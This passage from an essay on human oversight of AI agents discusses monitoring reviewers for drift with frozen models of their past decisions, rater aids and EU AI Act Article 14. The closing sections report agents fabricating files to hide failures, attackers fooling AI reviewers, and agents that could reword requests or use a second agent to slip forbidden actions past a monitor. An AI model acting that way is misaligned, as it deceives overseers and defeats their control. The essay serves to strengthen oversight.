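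A security professional who reviews requests for a living may have a much better standard than the testers. But companies are taking this work away from people. Anthropic made its classifier the default on several subscription plans in August 2026, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In OpenAI's snapshot, only 3 of the 720 requests reached the user. At that rate, the coding reviewer would get less than one request a day and take about 48 years to fill her log of 10,000 decisions. The requests that reached her would also be the unusual ones, which are the hardest to predict from her past decisions.

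### Signals of weakening oversight

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents wears away the attention and skill that the job requires. Among their remedies is to monitor the overseer's behaviour for signs of decline. Most of the signs they propose don't require a model of her decisions:

| Signal | What would cause concern | Does it need a policy model? |
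|---|---|---|
| Review time | She decides faster but approves as often, or spends no longer on complex requests | No |
| Disagreement with the agent | She refuses less and less | Not to count refusals, but it helps to explain them |
| Evidence-seeking | She stops asking for more information when the stakes rise | No |
| Planted errors | She misses mistakes that the company inserted | No |
| The agent's style | Its output gets more confident or easier to skim as she tires | No, though a frozen model could supply one sign of tiredness |

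A policy model is most useful when an overseer starts to disagree with the agents less often, which could mean that the overseer is giving in or that the agents have improved. Suppose the coding reviewer escalated 22% of requests in spring and 12% in autumn. The company can take a model of her spring decisions, frozen since then, and run it on the autumn requests. If the model predicts that she would escalate 13% of them, the requests have probably become safer. If it predicts 21%, she is probably judging similar requests more leniently, and repeat cases could confirm this.

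Even then, fewer refusals needn't mean weaker oversight. The Decoder reports figures from Anthropic showing that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic thinks they had changed strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in. A policy model fitted to approvals would not detect this change, because a user who no longer gets requests makes no decisions that the model could compare.

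Planted errors are the most direct test of a reviewer because the company knows the right answers, but the results accumulate slowly. Suppose the reviewer's catch rate falls from 80% to 60%. With 40 planted errors before the fall and 40 after it, chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 10 points, so the company could be fairly confident that the fall was real. At one planted error a day, collecting those results would take 80 working days. A frozen model uses every decision the reviewer makes, so it can help the company detect a possible fall much sooner, and the company can then plant more errors to test whether it is real.

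Mitchell and colleagues propose these signals but didn't test them. They also warn that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop working once people know about it. For example, a reviewer whose manager tracks her review time can leave each script open for an extra minute without reading it.

### Rating model outputs

A rater's log should include the question put to the AI model, the model's answer, her rating and the sources she opened. Suppose she usually marks a sentence as inaccurate when its source supports only half of it. She would depart from that practice if she read a source about adults and then passed a sentence saying a drug is "safe for adults and children". The assistant could show her four half-supported sentences she has marked inaccurate, with her ratings hidden, and prompt her to check the source again for the claim about children.

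A single mistake matters less when an overseer rates answers for training than when she approves actions. A wrongly approved script runs, while a wrong rating is one of thousands, and random mistakes in ratings largely average out. Reducing these mistakes still saves money, because halving the spread of a rater's random errors makes an average as precise as collecting four times as many ratings would. But if she always prefers confident answers, training will reward confidence, and flags based on her past judgments will help preserve that preference.

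When an overseer evaluates models, drift in her standards may do more damage than occasional lapses. Suppose she scores 400 answers from one model in March and 400 from its successor in June, on a scale from 0 to 10, with random errors of 1.5 points. Those errors would typically shift the difference between the two averages by only about 0.1 points. If she has become half a point more generous by June, that would add half a point to the new model's average, about five times as much. Rescoring some of the March answers, mixed in with the June ones, would reveal the drift.

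### Evidence and critiques

Raters also make mistakes because they lack a fact, and reminding them of their own habits can't fix those. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested other kinds of help at Google DeepMind. Raters judged whether sentences written by Gemini, Google's AI model, were accurate. An AI fact-checker judged the same sentences by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict. It checked each sentence 50 times, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave the most common verdict.

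Over 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of raters and 75.1% for individual raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for the majority vote. Using the majority vote on those sentences and the fact-checker on the rest was more accurate than using either alone, at 89.3% overall.

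Separate groups of raters then saw different parts of the fact-checker's output. On the 280 hard sentences, only one version made them significantly more accurate than no help: the search results with the selected quotations, and no reasoning or verdict. These are the results, split by whether the fact-checker's own verdict was right:

| What raters saw | When the fact-checker was right | When it was wrong |
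|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

With majority votes from raters who saw the quotations, accuracy over all 1,918 sentences rose to 91.3%.

Critiques have a more mixed record. Jain and colleagues also showed some raters one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it wasn't. This didn't help when the fact-checker was right or hurt when it was wrong, possibly because raters ignored the arguments. Jain and colleagues also cite CriticGPT, a model that points out flaws in other models' output. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than it did alone.

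The quotations helped raters without giving them an answer, which is some reason to think a flag could help even if it withholds the model's prediction. But the quotations contained facts about the sentence, which a flag doesn't. A company that can afford only one aid for fact-checking should probably choose to provide evidence. It could still use a policy model to decide when to show raters that evidence a second time, though nobody appears to have tried this.

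In a later round, the pool of raters had more practice, and individual raters without help were right 82.7% of the time, up from 75.1%. On the hard sentences, the quotations no longer made a significant difference to accuracy, and the full output with verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate.

If one rater had improved as much as the pool did, at least 7.6 of her verdicts in every 100 would have changed from wrong to right. A frozen policy model that accurately reproduced her early verdicts would have counted each of these corrections as a departure.

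### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act addresses over-reliance on AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants. Ordinary coding agents would probably fall outside this class. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables its overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system.

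These duties won't apply to stand-alone high-risk systems until 2 December 2027, or to those built into products until 2 August 2028, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. The delay covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, as the law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, so it includes Article 14, which is in section 2.

The clause on over-reliance requires only that overseers can be aware of the tendency, not that they resist it. A policy model could make that awareness more specific than a general warning. For example, a recruiter might learn that she accepted 96% of the system's rankings last month, although a frozen model of her earlier decisions predicted 85%. The comparison would not alert a recruiter who had accepted nearly every ranking from her first day, because the model would predict the same high rate.

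It is unclear whether such a notice would help a company comply. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective or when overseers recognise their own automation bias, the legal term for this over-reliance.

### When consistency is no protection

An overseer can be consistent in her judgments and still be unable to assess the work. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), catching an AI system's errors depends on whether the errors are detectable, whether the overseer can recognise them and whether she can act on them. A flag helps only when all three conditions hold and she has made a mistake she would not usually make. The poor results of the fresh testers and the unaided raters are indirect evidence of this limit, though neither experiment measured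 how consistent each person's judgments were.

Gaube and colleagues also warn of an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. A low number of flags could add to this illusion if managers took an overseer's consistency as proof that the oversight worked.

New kinds of AI behaviour are a further problem because the reviewer has no past decisions about them. Suppose an agent that is not allowed to delete a folder asks a second agent to do it. The request mentions a test server and no password, so the policy model predicts "allow". If the reviewer suspects a problem and escalates, the assistant flags her decision even though it is right. The assistant could instead measure how much each request differs from anything in her log and, when the difference is large, replace the flag with a notice that she has no comparable past decisions. This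 argument is based on how policy models work, and nobody seems to have tested either the problem or the remedy with overseers of agents.

The agents may also change the overseer. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired people approve fluent summaries, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and training produces agents whose plans are even easier to approve without scrutiny. They argue for this loop, which wouldn't require anyone to intend it, but don't demonstrate it.

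A frozen model might reveal such a shift, but it should read the script and not the agent's description of it. Otherwise, a persuasive description could sway the model's prediction along with her judgment. Anthropic's engineers took this precaution by withholding the agent's own messages and the output of its tools from their classifier. They found that including this material made the classifier worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Because they tested a classifier, the result only suggests that the precaution would work for a policy model.

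A growing gap between her decisions and the frozen model's would not show its cause. The company could test whether the agent's summaries are influencing her by hiding them on a random tenth of requests. If she escalates 20% of requests without a summary and 12% with one, the summaries are swaying her. Someone else should review these figures, because an overseer whose standard has slipped may find it hard to notice. Gaube and colleagues recommend dividing oversight this way, with some people checking individual outputs and others watching for trends.

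The assistant is itself an AI system, and similar systems have failed in tests. Anthropic's classifier let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses the engineers examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented, for instance because the user had once approved something similar. Trębacz and colleagues found that people and AI systems acting as attackers could mislead OpenAI's AI reviewer into approving commands. They also say that the reviewer offers no protection against a model that strategically hides its intentions.

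A policy model carries an extra risk because it predicts what one particular overseer will approve. Mitchell and colleagues point out that an agent able to predict what an overseer won't inspect could hide harmful actions from her. They cite work in which agents concealed their failures, for example by fabricating files, though those agents weren't given a model of their overseer. If the coding agents could query the reviewer's policy model, they could reword a request until the model predicted "allow". The company should therefore keep the model, the log and the flags on a system that the agents can't access.
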